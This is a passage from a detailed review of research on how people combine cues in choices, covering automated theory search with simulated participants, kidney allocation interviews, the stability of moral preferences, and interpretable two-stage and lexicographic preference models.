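| 1 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | chooses the majority's product | weighted-additive, with validities as weights |
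| 3 | 0.73, 0.51, 0.34, 0.22 | chooses the majority's product, narrowly | |
| 5 | 0.59, 0.33, 0.17, 0.08 | chooses the best expert's product | take-the-best |

At γ = 5, the weights fall steeply enough to match take-the-best. The theory's error was 0.0097 in AutoCog's own ten experiments. Jagadish and colleagues also tested the theory on the 2014 data, which AutoCog had not used in its search.

| Model | Squared error on the 2014 data | Typical miss |
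| --- | --- | --- |
| Validity raised to an exponent | 0.038 | 19 points |
| Weighted-additive | 0.054 | 23 points |
| Take-the-best | 0.076 | 28 points |
| Tallying | 0.078 | 28 points |

The exponent model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the actual choice rates, so it ranked the pairs very well. Its typical error was large, probably partly because the permitted settings let up to half of a simulated person's choices be random, which pulls the predictions towards 50%. Its lead over the weighted-additive rule is uncertain, since the standard errors are about 0.005 and 0.011.

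This was again a weighted-additive rule with the validities as weights. In the three example pairs, an exponent of 3 gives leads in nearly the same proportions as subtracting 0.5 from each validity. The exponent may therefore have done better than the rival partly because it corrected the rival's weights. The formula also resembles one that psychologists already had, because the network model of Glöckner and Betsch starts with weights of (v − 0.5)^P.

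### One mechanism or several kinds of people?

Jagadish and colleagues say the exponent model unifies the three rules. In their view, take-the-best and tallying are the extremes of a single way of weighing evidence, much as Parpart and colleagues treated them as extremes of a statistical model. But AutoCog's accuracy scores use the share of a group that chose each product, which can hide differences between people, as it can with gambles.

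Suppose that 70 of 100 people always follow the weighted-additive rule and the other 30 always follow take-the-best. Compare this group with 100 identical people who have an exponent of 3 and make some mistakes.

| Share choosing the best expert's product | 70 weighers and 30 take-the-best users | 100 identical people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority with the best expert | 100% | nearly 100% |
| Majority against the best expert | 30% | 30% |
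| Tied count | 100% | 97% |

The shares barely differ, but the individual records would differ clearly. Over 32 choices where the majority is against the best expert, each take-the-best user would side with the best expert every time, each weigher would never do so, and each of the identical people would do so about ten times.

Hilbig and Moshagen did classify individuals, and their results suggest that most people weigh the experts' ratings in this task. Participants best described by the weighted-additive rule mostly sided with the majority against the best expert, which someone using take-the-best would not do. This fits older evidence that take-the-best is uncommon when all cues are free and visible.

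AutoCog's other final theory for yes-or-no ratings gave each simulated person two rules, take-the-best and a weighted sum, and a personal probability of using each rule on each choice. Its error over the ten experiments was 0.048, about five times the exponent model's. This is some evidence against mixtures, but the result depends on the range of probabilities the program allowed.

The dispute could continue even if the exponent model fitted everyone's choices. If people's exponents clustered near zero and at five or more, it would be natural to divide people into tallyers and take-the-best users. A smooth spread between those values would favour a single mechanism, although a person who switched between rules could also appear to have an intermediate exponent.

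### Graded ratings and diminishing returns

In a second run with people, the experts could give scores, for example from 0 to 5. AutoCog started from take-the-best and tallying, and after ten more experiments it had two theories:

- Diminishing returns: people pass each score through a curve that flattens as scores rise, then multiply by the expert's validity and add. Going from 0 to 1 matters more than going from 4 to 5.
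- A value threshold: people treat each score as satisfactory or not, then add up the validities of the experts who gave a satisfactory score.

Both theories had an average error of 0.018, compared with 0.138 for the starting theories. Jagadish and colleagues preferred diminishing returns because the threshold theory was noncommittal more often. It gave a probability between 45% and 55% for 72 of the 134 pairs, compared with 27 for diminishing returns.

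They then tested diminishing returns on new people, after preregistering their predictions and analysis. The first test, with 50 people, used pairs on which diminishing returns and an older rule predicted different choices. Participants' choices matched diminishing returns more often than the weighted-additive rule (by 26 percentage points), tallying (36 points) and take-the-best (27 points). All three differences were statistically significant.

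The other two tests used a separate group of 100 people. In one, a product might have scores of 1 and 4 from two experts, while its rival had 0 and 5. Each product leads by one point with one expert, but the first product leads at the low end of the scale. Participants chose the product with the low-end advantage 58% of the time (95% confidence interval 54% to 62%).

In the last test, participants saw the same differences at two levels. For example, they might compare scores of 2 and 0 with scores of 0 and 2, and later 5 and 3 with 3 and 5. If returns diminish, the preference should be weaker at the higher level. Participants chose the expected product 77.4% of the time at the lower level and 74.5% at the higher level. This 2.9-point difference is weak evidence for diminishing returns. It was significant in the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.036), but its 95% confidence interval (−0.3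 to 6.1 points) includes zero.

The new study did not test diminishing returns against the threshold theory, which had been equally accurate. A group of people with different thresholds can look as if it has diminishing returns. Suppose four of ten people are satisfied by a score of at least 1, three require at least 2, two require at least 3 and one requires at least 4. Each additional point then satisfies fewer additional people.

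| Score | People who find it satisfactory |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 of 10 |
| 1 | 4 of 10 |
| 2 | 7 of 10 |
| 3 | 9 of 10 |
| 4 or 5 | 10 of 10 |

The count rises steeply and then flattens. Such a group would also tend to prefer advantages at the low end and have weaker preferences when all the scores are high. The tests are therefore good evidence against rules that treat every point alike or ignore amounts, but they don't show that any individual has a smooth curve.

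### Searching with simulated participants

Experiments with people take time and money, so the AutoCog team also tried replacing the participants with Centaur (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*). They ran 25 cycles on graded ratings, with two experiments per cycle and 25 simulated participants in each. They then tested the final theories on the ten experiments from the earlier run with people.

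| Theory | Source | Squared error on human choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diminishing returns | search with people | 0.018 |
| Value threshold | search with people | 0.018 |
| Possible stop at each expert | search with Centaur | 0.021 |
| Gaps relative to the largest gap | search with Centaur | 0.034 |
| Take-the-best | starting theory | 0.110 |
| Tallying | starting theory | 0.161 |

The better theory from Centaur resembles a difference threshold with a blurred edge. It goes through the experts in order of validity. At each one, the probability of stopping is

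λr^α / (r^α + θ^α)

where r is the gap between the two products' scores divided by the largest gap for any expert, and λ, α and θ are personal settings. If nothing stops the search, the theory weighs all the ratings. Suppose that there are two experts. The better one scores A one point higher and the other scores B four points higher, so r is 0.25 and then 1. With λ = 0.8, α = 2 and θ = 0.5, there is a 16% chance of stopping at the better expert, which favours A, and a 54% chance of stopping at the other, which favours B. The remaining 30% goes to weighing both ratings. The program never actually stops, however. It looks at every rating and averages over these possibilities, so even its own calculation doesn't follow the steps in its description.

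Jagadish and colleagues use the result to answer Centaur's critics. They argue that a simulator can be useful in a search without reproducing human behaviour exactly, as long as it gets right the differences that separate one theory from another. They also note that participants in this task receive no feedback and each choice is independent of the last, so the problems with sequences that Namazova and colleagues found should matter less.

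The transfer to people is evidence for this argument, because the search did not use the human choices in the final test. The theories from the earlier run had an advantage there, since AutoCog had developed them on those ten experiments. But take-the-best and tallying are easy to beat when scores are graded, because they ignore amounts. The language model that wrote the theories could also draw on decades of published research about choice, which may explain some of the success.

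The test was also fairly close to Centaur's training data, which included product choices with yes-or-no ratings, though not graded ones. Jagadish and colleagues recommend using simulated participants early in a search, while the theories make clearly different predictions and the experiments resemble the simulator's training data. They would switch to human participants once either condition fails.

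## Interviews about who should get a kidney

Researchers can also ask people how they decide instead of inferring the rule from their choices. Between January and July 2024, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public online about kidney allocation. The researchers asked each participant to imagine joining a hospital committee that was writing new allocation rules. Participants first said which facts about a patient should count. They then thought aloud while choosing between two patients in each of three comparisons.

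The first comparison was based on what each person had said mattered. If someone had named waiting time and dependents, for example, one patient had waited longer, the other had more dependents, and the two were otherwise alike. The second and third comparisons were the same for everyone. They came from an earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), where many people had changed their answers to them.

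| | Second: A | Second: B | Third: A | Third: B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Dependents | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours afterwards | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | normal | overweight | underweight | obese |

The interviewers added a sixth feature, serious past crimes. Fourteen of the 20 participants chose A in the second comparison, and 12 chose A in the third.

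### The rules people described

Ten of the 20 participants used a threshold or some other nonlinear reading of a feature. Four, for example, thought waiting time mattered only once it reached five to ten years. The interviewer had told everyone that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, so this threshold probably came from the interview.

The table lists the main rules and how many participants Keswani and colleagues cite for each. Many participants appear in more than one row.

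| What people described | People | In one person's words | Closest formal rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependents count as none or any | 3 | "more binary than necessarily thinking about number of dependents" | Value threshold |
| Small differences do not count | 7 | "the difference between the years being on the waitlist is small" | Difference threshold |
| The most important feature decides, unless the patients are close on it | 4 | "that's only if the first factor is close" | Difference threshold, one cue at a time |
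| One feature settles a hard case | 8 | "I would just go with who's been on the waiting list the longest" | Take-the-best |
| Each patient gets points | 4 | "that gives them 3 points" | Tallying or weighted-additive |

The participant who ignored a two-year gap in waiting time also called dependents "more binary." In the second comparison, the differences in waiting time and dependents did not meet this person's thresholds, so they chose A for the five extra years of life.

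In the second comparison, another participant gave A three points, for dependents, added life and weight, and gave B two, for work hours and waiting time. This person chose A and said that dependents and added life should count for more. Tallying and a weighted sum would both have led to that choice. In the third comparison, the same person fell back on the most important feature alone. DeepSeek-R1 proposed the same rule for the product task, counting first and using the best cue to break ties.

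The eight people who settled a hard case on one feature did not necessarily follow take-the-best. The person who decided by the waiting list had first said that the positives and negatives cancelled out, which sounds more like a tally with a tie-breaker. Another considered dependents, weight and added life, and found the case really difficult before deciding on added life. Take-the-best would have stopped at the first feature that differed. These people considered several features before giving one reason for their decision, so the interviews are better evidence that people decide on one reason than that they stop searching once they find one.

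### Changing weights and changing minds

For some participants, the importance of one feature depended on another. Two said that dependents matter only when they are young, or when the patient is young enough to have young dependents. A linear model that gives each dependent a fixed number of points can't represent this. The comparisons did not state anyone's age, so these participants had to guess. Four people said they needed more information to decide. If they assume different things at different times, they can give different answers about the same two patients.

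Another participant gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other ways. The weight then depends on both patients at once, as with a difference threshold, which can lead someone to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Four of the 20 interviewees changed their opinions during the interview. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two changed their minds about whether dependents were important. Another said work hours should not matter, but in the second comparison began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. A model fitted to all of this person's choices would average over two different views.

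After the comparisons, the interviewers described five strategies and asked how well each matched the participant's own. The strategies were following one's gut, minimising regret, choosing the most satisfying option, using if-then rules, and giving the features weights. Most people said weighting fitted best, with if-then rules second. They could say which features weighed more but could not give exact weights.

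This is weak evidence for the weighted-additive rule. Its description included the phrase "add and/or compare the weights", and someone who uses take-the-best also compares the importance of features. An order of importance without numbers fits either rule. Keswani and colleagues found the five descriptions of little use, partly because many participants mixed up their own strategy with the policy they would recommend. The two can differ, since someone could decide by gut feeling and still want a hospital to use points. The committee scenario encouraged the confusion because participants had to choose a patient and think about future policy at the same time.

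### Can people report how they choose?

People may give reasons that had little to do with their choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

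Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by considering what would be a plausible cause, without observing their own thinking. On this view, reports are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Added life and dependents meet both conditions, so the kidney participants may have named the right features. But an interview could easily miss a less plausible influence, such as which patient appeared on the left.

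One answer in the kidney interviews seems to give a plausible reason that was not the real one. The person who gave waiting time more weight explained this by saying that the differences in dependents and added life were smaller in the third comparison than in the second. But the difference in dependents was one in both comparisons, and the difference in added life had grown from five years to ten. The explanation doesn't fit these numbers, though the person may well have given waiting time more weight.

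More recent evidence is more favorable to self-reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine features. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature and which of three simplifying rules they had used, if any. The researchers compared these reports with the models that best fitted each person's choices.

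For homes, the reported and fitted weights had an average correlation of 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For films, it was 0.57. Around half of the people choosing homes had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the correlations only slightly. People were less accurate about how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported all three simplifying rules, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

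Morris and colleagues also paid other people to work out the weights and rules from a participant's choices. These observers were less accurate than the participants, which suggests that people do more than infer their reasons from their behaviour. But participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personality or reasoning measures predicted who would be accurate. The researchers had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose.

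If these results carry over to moral choices, the kidney interviews are more reliable about which features mattered to people than about how people combined them. There is also some direct evidence on kidney choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people who had completed five sessions of comparisons to rate each feature's influence. The extended version reports that people with the most stable answers relied on few features but rated more features as influential. The differences between groups were barely significant, and not significant when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words.

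People who think aloud while choosing have less time to invent an explanation, although having to justify a choice to an interviewer may change it. Each person made only three choices, which is a larger weakness because nearly any rule can fit so few. Keswani and colleagues therefore could not check the reported rules against behaviour. The 20 participants also leaned liberal and were deciding about imaginary patients. The interviews show that some people describe such rules, but the counts don't establish how common the rules are.

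### Asking the same question again

Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people give the same answer when they see the same two patients again. In each of two studies, people made 60 choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They analysed answers from 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

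Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched their most frequent one. Someone who chose A eight times out of ten was 80% stable. Average stability was about 99% when nearly everyone agreed on the right patient. For controversial comparisons, about 10% to 18% of answers differed from the person's usual choice, including about 14% for both comparisons that Keswani and colleagues later used in the interviews. Only five of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time on all six repeated comparisons.

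People took longer over their unusual answers, so carelessness does not seem to be the main explanation. In the comparison later used third in the interviews, unusual answers averaged 13.7 seconds and usual ones 9.1. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either. In one comparison the patients differed on all five features, yet answers were 99% stable because nearly all the important features favoured the same patient.

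The best predictor of whether a person's answer changed was how close the two patients' scores were in a linear model fitted to that person's choices. This is consistent with a person who weighs the features with some noise. It is also consistent with a person who uses a difference threshold, finds every gap too small, and has to guess, so their answers change even though their rule stays the same.

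Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in the rule itself. They trained a separate model on each session and measured how often two models predicted the same choice across all possible pairs of patients. For comparison, they simulated people who used take-the-best with a fixed order of features and never made a mistake. The table shows the second study's results for random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees.

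| Models compared | Average agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Two sessions of the same real person | 80% |
| Two sessions of the same simulated person | 89% |
| All the answers of two different real people | 73% |

Models fitted to the choices of a perfectly consistent simulated person still disagreed on 11% of pairs, because 60 choices are too few to determine the rule. The researchers took the lower agreement for real people as evidence that people changed how they made decisions from one session to the next. But the simulated people made no random errors, and such errors by real people would also have lowered the agreement.

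*Moral Change or Noise?* repeated the exercise with 404 participants who completed at least three of five sessions. Each patient had eight features, and six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. These participants may have been unusually conscientious, since another 823 people passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions.

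Some people relied more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about, and their choices alone can't show which. Researchers should trust the early answers if the cause was tiredness, and the late ones if it was learning.

### How unstable answers limit accuracy

Suppose that a person chooses A over B with probability p each time the pair appears, and that each answer is independent of the others. The best a model can do is always predict the more common answer, so its accuracy can't exceed

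max(p, 1 − p)

If p is 0.86, the ceiling is 86% even for a model that exactly represents how the person decides, so more data or a larger neural network can't raise it.

The highest accuracy a model can reach on a whole test depends on the mix of comparisons. If 70% of the pairs are easy, with 99% stability, and 30% are hard, with 86% stability, the ceiling is about 95%. A model with 85% accuracy would be close to the ceiling on a test of only hard pairs, but about 10 points below it on this mixture. Cousins and colleagues faced this kind of limit when they fitted their kidney model to Boerstler's data.

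Measured stability slightly overstates the ceiling on prediction accuracy, because the researcher identifies a person's usual answer from the same answers used to calculate stability. Someone who answered the same question ten times by tossing a coin would appear 62% stable on average, although nobody could expect to predict the next answer correctly more than half the time.

Instability also makes it harder to tell which rule a person uses. Imagine that one model always predicts the person's usual choice, while another has the wrong rule and gets the usual choice wrong on 10% of pairs. With perfectly stable answers, they would score 100% and 90%. With 86% stability on every pair, the first scores 86%. The second scores

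0.9 × 86% + 0.1 × 14% = 78.8%

so the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 7. A researcher then needs more choices to be confident that the first model is better.

*Moral Change or Noise?* reports more prediction errors for less stable people. The researchers grouped participants by the stability of their answers and of the models fitted to each session. A neural Bradley-Terry model trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unstable in both ways than for people stable in both. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points.

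The ceiling applies only if p stays the same. If someone chose A in the first five sessions and B in the last five, their stability would be only 50%, but a model given the date of the change could predict every answer. For the least stable group, models trained on one session generally became less accurate over time, which suggests that at least some of these people's preferences were drifting. A model trained on a single session cannot predict such a change.

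## A model built to learn kidney allocation rules

Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Cousins and colleagues, five of whom also worked on the interview study, argue that the usual models don't suit such people. They say a linear model can't represent this threshold, while a neural network may learn it, but as part of a "hopelessly opaque process" that doesn't show how the threshold affects the decision. They therefore built a model in which rules of this kind can be read directly, and fitted it to each person separately.

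### Editing and combining

The model has two stages. In the first, an editing function turns each feature of a patient into a score. For example, a function that gives 0 for no dependents and 1 for any other number is a value threshold. The function can also follow a straight line, rise by less with each additional dependent, or give every value the same score if the person ignores the feature. The fitting procedure learns a score for each value of the feature, so the researcher doesn't choose the function's shape.

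In the second stage, a fixed rule combines the scores and chooses a patient. Cousins and colleagues mention tallying, a version of take-the-best and the Bradley-Terry formula as possible rules, but their fitted models all add up scores. They call one version tallying because it averages the scores without further weights. Tallying usually means counting reasons, but in this version a large advantage on one feature can outweigh small advantages on two others.

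The model can also edit one feature differently depending on the value of another, called the context. Some interviewees, for example, said that dependents matter only when the patient is young. With age as the context, the model could learn one curve for dependents when the patient is young and a flat one when the patient is old.

### Five axioms

Cousins and colleagues also derive the model from five axioms about the response function H(A, B), the probability of choosing A over B.

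| Axiom | In plain words |
| --- | --- |
| Complementarity | The order of presentation makes no difference, so H(A, B) = 1 − H(B, A). |
| Weak transitivity | H(A, C) can be calculated from H(A, B) and H(B, C). |
| Codomain span | For every patient and every probability between 0 and 1, there is a rival whom that patient would beat with exactly that probability. |
| Noninteractive compositionality | The effect of changing two features of a patient can be calculated from the effects of changing each alone. |
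| Conditionally interactive compositionality | The same holds for all features outside the context. |

The first three axioms together give

H(A, B) = σ(s(A) − s(B))

where s is a score for each patient and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The proof shows that any continuous method of calculating H(A, C) from the other two probabilities must amount to adding on some rescaled axis. In the Bradley-Terry model, for example, two leads of one point (a 73% chance each) add up to a lead of two points (88%). The axioms don't require σ to be the Bradley-Terry curve. That follows if a third option never changes the ratio between the chances of choosing the first two, an assumption known as Luce's choice axiom.

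Adding the fourth axiom splits the score into one part for each feature:

s(A) = h₁(a₁) + h₂(a₂) + … + h_d(a_d)

Here a₁ is A's value on the first feature and h₁ is the editing function for that feature. This is an additive model. If the fifth axiom replaces the fourth, each editing function can change with the context. The model is then a decision tree that branches on the context, with a separate additive model at the end of each branch.

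Logistic regression is a special case. If every editing function is a straight line, hᵢ(aᵢ) = wᵢaᵢ, the formula becomes

H(A, B) = σ(w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + w_d(a_d − b_d))

and with the Bradley-Terry curve for σ, this is logistic regression on the differences between the patients. Cousins and colleagues replace the straight lines with a looser requirement, that each curve must either never fall or never rise. A threshold meets this requirement, and so do diminishing returns.

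### Which choosers the axioms exclude

The paper presents weak transitivity as a mild assumption that doesn't require transitive preferences or a single score for each option, and taken alone, the axiom is mild. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. Whichever patient we start from, that patient beats the one two steps around the cycle 10% of the time, so H(A, C) can be calculated from H(A, B) and H(B, C), as the axiom requires.

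But codomain span removes this possibility. Together, the first three axioms give each patient a single score, and scores assigned separately can't produce a cycle. The model therefore can't represent people whose difference thresholds make their preferences cyclic. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that people sometimes violate transitivity. They say their axioms describe a person's ideal decision process, and leave open whether an AI system should follow that process or the one the person actually uses.

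Codomain span can't hold in the experiments either. One of the two studies described patients by four features with three values each, so only 81 different patients are possible, and no patient can have a rival for every probability between 0 and 1. The paper has a separate result for finite sets that assumes only complementarity, but that result places almost no restriction on choices. If A, B and C have scores of 1, 2 and 4, the differences are −1 for A minus B, −2 for B minus C and 3 for C minus A. A function that returns 90% for each of these differences reproduces the cycle, because it uses the difference only to identify the pair. Transitivity comes from requiring that a higher score always improves a patient's chance of being chosen, which is a substantial assumption about people.

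The fourth axiom is also slightly too weak for the additive formula. Suppose each feature earns a patient some points, and the chance of choosing B is B's points divided by the total for both patients. A and B start with 2 points each. Improving either of two features would bring B to 4 points and make the odds 2 to 1 in B's favour. Improving both would bring B to 6 points and make the odds 3 to 1. The odds after two changes always equal the sum of the separate odds minus one, so the axiom holds, but the additive formula multiplies the separate odds and gives 4 to 1. The theorem needs a stronger axiom, though this doesn't affect the fitted models, which assume addition from the start.

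### Accuracy on real and simulated people

Cousins and colleagues used answers that Boerstler and colleagues had collected over two weeks. After removing repeated comparisons and sessions with failed attention checks, they had 15 people in Study One, with about 383 answers each, and 40 in Study Two, with about 330 each. For each person, they trained every model on a random 70% of the answers, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 20 times. They limited the context to one feature, which they chose by testing each candidate on part of the training data.

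They also simulated five people, DM1 to DM5, with rules based on the interviews. Each simulated person made 1,000 choices between patients described by dependents, years of life gained, waiting time and past crimes.

| Simulated person | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| DM1 | One point for more added life than the other patient, one for having any dependents, one for waiting more than six years; then add random noise |
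| DM2 | Any dependents first, then added life, then waiting time |
| DM3 | Add the number of dependents, the logarithm of added life (rounded down), and one point for waiting at least five years |
| DM4 | The rounded logarithm of added life first, then dependents, then waiting time |
| DM5 | Count the features that favour each patient |

The next table gives average out-of-sample accuracy. The two versions of the model differ in how they penalise errors during training. Cross-entropy penalises the model for giving a low probability to the person's choice, while hinge loss penalises it unless the chosen patient leads by a clear margin.

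| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-stage, cross-entropy | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Two-stage, hinge loss | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Bradley-Terry with a neural score | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

In predicting real people's choices, the two-stage model was no more accurate than logistic regression in Study One and at most one percentage point more accurate in Study Two. The two models also had comparable accuracy for each participant. There may have been little room for improvement, because people did not always answer the same comparison the same way. When Boerstler and colleagues repeated comparisons, people gave their usual answer 96% of the time in Study One and 93% in Study Two. Half of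 those comparisons were meant to be controversial, however, so these figures may not apply to random pairs.

Random pairs also make a threshold hard to detect. If patients are equally likely to have 0, 1 or 2 dependents, only two pairs in nine compare one dependent with two, and other features often determine the choice in those pairs. A straight line can therefore be wrong about the effect of a second dependent and still predict nearly every answer.

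The neural Bradley-Terry model did badly for a different reason, which was too little training data. A large enough network can represent any score that the two-stage model can, but in Study Two it had only about 230 training answers per person and scored 12 points lower. The two-stage model's restrictions seem to help it learn from small samples. When Cousins and colleagues varied the training set from 10 to 100 comparisons, the two-stage model needed fewer comparisons than the others to reach high accuracy. Its advantage was clearest on the simulated people.

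The simulated people were a favourable test for the two-stage model, because most of their rules consist of thresholds and diminishing returns, which its editing functions can represent. The model beat both logistic regression and the neural network on four of the five people. The exception was DM5, whose tallying can produce cycles of preference that no set of scores can match.

### Participant P4

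Cousins and colleagues look closely at one real participant, P4 in Study One. The table shows what they could learn from each of three models fitted to P4's answers.

| Pattern in P4's choices | Two-stage | Logistic | Decision tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependents and alcohol matter most | yes | yes | yes |
| Past crimes hardly matter | yes | yes | no |
| Added life matters only for patients without dependents | yes | no | yes |
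| The first dependent matters much more than the second | yes | no | yes |
| Added life and alcohol have thresholds that depend on dependents | yes | no | no |
| Accuracy | 78% | 76% | 70% |

Suppose two patients each have one dependent, and the transplant would give one of them ten more years of life and the other twenty. According to the two-stage model, the extra decade makes no difference to P4, but it could if neither patient had dependents. Logistic regression gives the extra decade the same weight in both cases, because each feature has a single slope.

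The two-stage account is the most detailed, but its lead in accuracy is weak evidence that the details are right. If P4 gave about as many answers as the average participant, each test set had about 115 answers, so a lead of two percentage points is about two answers. The accuracies varied by four or five points between random splits. P4 was also harder to predict than most participants, since the average accuracy in this study was 90%.

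The threshold on dependents is uncertain for another reason. Study One had no patients with more than two dependents, and a second dependent still seemed to count a little for P4. A person who cares less about each additional dependent could produce the same curve. Including patients with three, four and five dependents would help separate these explanations.

The interaction between dependents and added life can also be read in more than one way. Suppose someone gives a patient a single point for having dependents, gaining at least two decades of life, or both. It is equally accurate to say that added life matters to this person only when the patient has no dependents, or that dependents matter only when the patient would gain less than two decades.

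### Simulated person DM1

Because the researchers know DM1's rule, they can check what the model recovers. In the pair of patients from the start of this report, A would gain 12 years of life, has one dependent and has waited six years. B would gain 11 years, has two dependents and has waited eight. DM1 gives A one point for added life and one for having dependents. It gives B one point for having dependents and one for waiting more than six years. The patients are tied, so the random noise determines the choice. If B had no dependents, A would lead by one point and DM1 would choose A 84% of the time.

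The fitted two-stage model recovered both value thresholds. Its curve for dependents jumps between none and one, and its curve for waiting time is higher beyond six years. Neither threshold is easy to see in the logistic model or the decision tree. The two-stage model predicted 76% of test choices correctly, compared with 74% for logistic regression and 68% for the tree. No model could have come close to 100%, because DM1's choices were noisy.

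However, the model can't represent DM1's point for added life, which depends only on which patient would gain more. Consider three patients who would gain 10, 15 and 20 years and are otherwise alike. DM1 gives the patient with more added life one point in every pair, and so chooses that patient 84% of the time. To match this, a score would have to satisfy

s(15) − s(10) = 1, s(20) − s(15) = 1 and s(20) − s(10) = 1

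But the first two equations imply that the third difference is 2, which gives a 98% chance at DM1's noise level. The best curve is a compromise that wrongly treats the size of the gain as mattering to DM1. DM1's rule never produces a cycle of preferred patients, so the problem isn't limited to people with intransitive preferences.

### What a readable curve can explain

Since the two-stage model predicts real people's choices about as well as logistic regression does, the argument for it depends on its explanations. Cousins and colleagues say the explanations still need testing in user studies, which could show how well people understand and trust the learned models. *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same researchers, reports survey evidence that many users consider it essential for an AI system to reason as they do when its reasons matter to them. This evidence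 is a reason to want such models, but it doesn't show that a particular curve is correct.

A person can also understand and trust a curve that is wrong. P4 might agree afterwards that "any dependents" is a sensible rule without having used it. Better evidence would come from asking people to describe their rules before they see the model's account, or from new comparisons in which the learned threshold and a gradual curve predict different choices. The simulations show that the method can recover a threshold when there is one, but not how often it finds a threshold in the choices of someone who has none.

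### Learning an order of features

Other researchers have built readable models around rules like take-the-best. Their algorithms look for an order of features that explains as many recorded comparisons as possible. In *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, Kohli and Jedidi (2007) worked out when a linear score can represent such an order and proposed a method for inferring the order from paired comparisons. They applied the method to preferences for personal computers and used simulations to test whether it could distinguish these rules from weighted sums.

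Finding the best order is hard because the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of features. Many algorithms therefore use a greedy search, which chooses the best feature for first place, then the best for second, and so on, without revising earlier choices. In *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, Moussa and Liu (2019) developed an exact method and a faster one that repeatedly varies and recombines candidate orders. The faster method came very close to the best possible order and predicted new preferences better than a greedy search.

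Evidence on how well these rules predict consumers' choices is mixed. Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli (2019), in *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference*, inferred rules for individuals choosing between tablet computers. The rules predicted choices substantially better than a multinomial logit model, which gives each product a score. But in *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences*, such learned rules predicted worse than a weighted model overall but better for a considerable minority of participants. The two kinds of model may therefore suit different people.

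A fixed order of features can't represent someone like P4, for whom the importance of one feature depends on another. Bräuning and Hüllermeier (2016), in *Learning Conditional Lexicographic Preference Trees*, allow both the order of features and the preferred values to change. Someone might prefer red wine with meat and white wine with fish, for example. Their algorithm, CLeRa, builds a tree from recorded comparisons:

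1. For each available feature, find the ranking of its values that best agrees with the comparisons.
2. Choose the feature with the highest value of (C − D) / (C + D), where C is the number of comparisons it gets right and D the number it gets wrong. Comparisons in which the options tie on the feature don't count.
3. Set aside the comparisons that this feature decides.
4. Divide the remaining comparisons by the value that the two options share, and repeat the procedure for each group.

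In the kidney example, the tree might compare dependents first. If both patients had none, it could compare added life next, and if both had one, waiting time. CLeRa can also combine two features into one step, which allows some trade-offs between them. But a patient who loses at the first step can't make up for it later, whereas in the two-stage model several small advantages can outweigh a large one.

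Bräuning and Hüllermeier tested CLeRa on 15 standard datasets. On the ten that allowed a comparison with other methods, all the methods performed similarly overall, though naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, did slightly better. CLeRa ranked 92% of pairs correctly on radar data, compared with 57% for a method with one fixed order. On German credit records it scored 63%, against 78% for naive Bayes. Many of these datasets record facts such as whether a radar signal was good, so the results show that CLeRa can learn useful rankings, but not that people choose this way. *Lexicographic preferences for predictive modeling of human decision making* (Bräuning, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2017) later applied a similar method to human decisions about how European companies account for gains and losses on their pension schemes.

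### Learning difference thresholds

None of the trees and scores above can represent a cycle caused by a difference threshold. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, developed a method called LORI that can. It learns several scores in order of priority, along with a threshold for each. The probability that option x is significantly better than option y on score i is

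1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ)))

where rᵢ is the score, εᵢ is the threshold and αᵢ controls how consistent the choices are. If neither option is significantly better, the decision passes to the next score.

Patients D, E and F from the earlier example would gain 10, 12 and 14 years of life and have waited 5, 3 and 1 years. In this case, added life comes first with a threshold of three years, waiting time comes second with a threshold of one year, and both α's are 4. D then beats E 96% of the time, E beats F 96% of the time, and F beats D 98% of the time. The two-stage model can't reproduce these probabilities.

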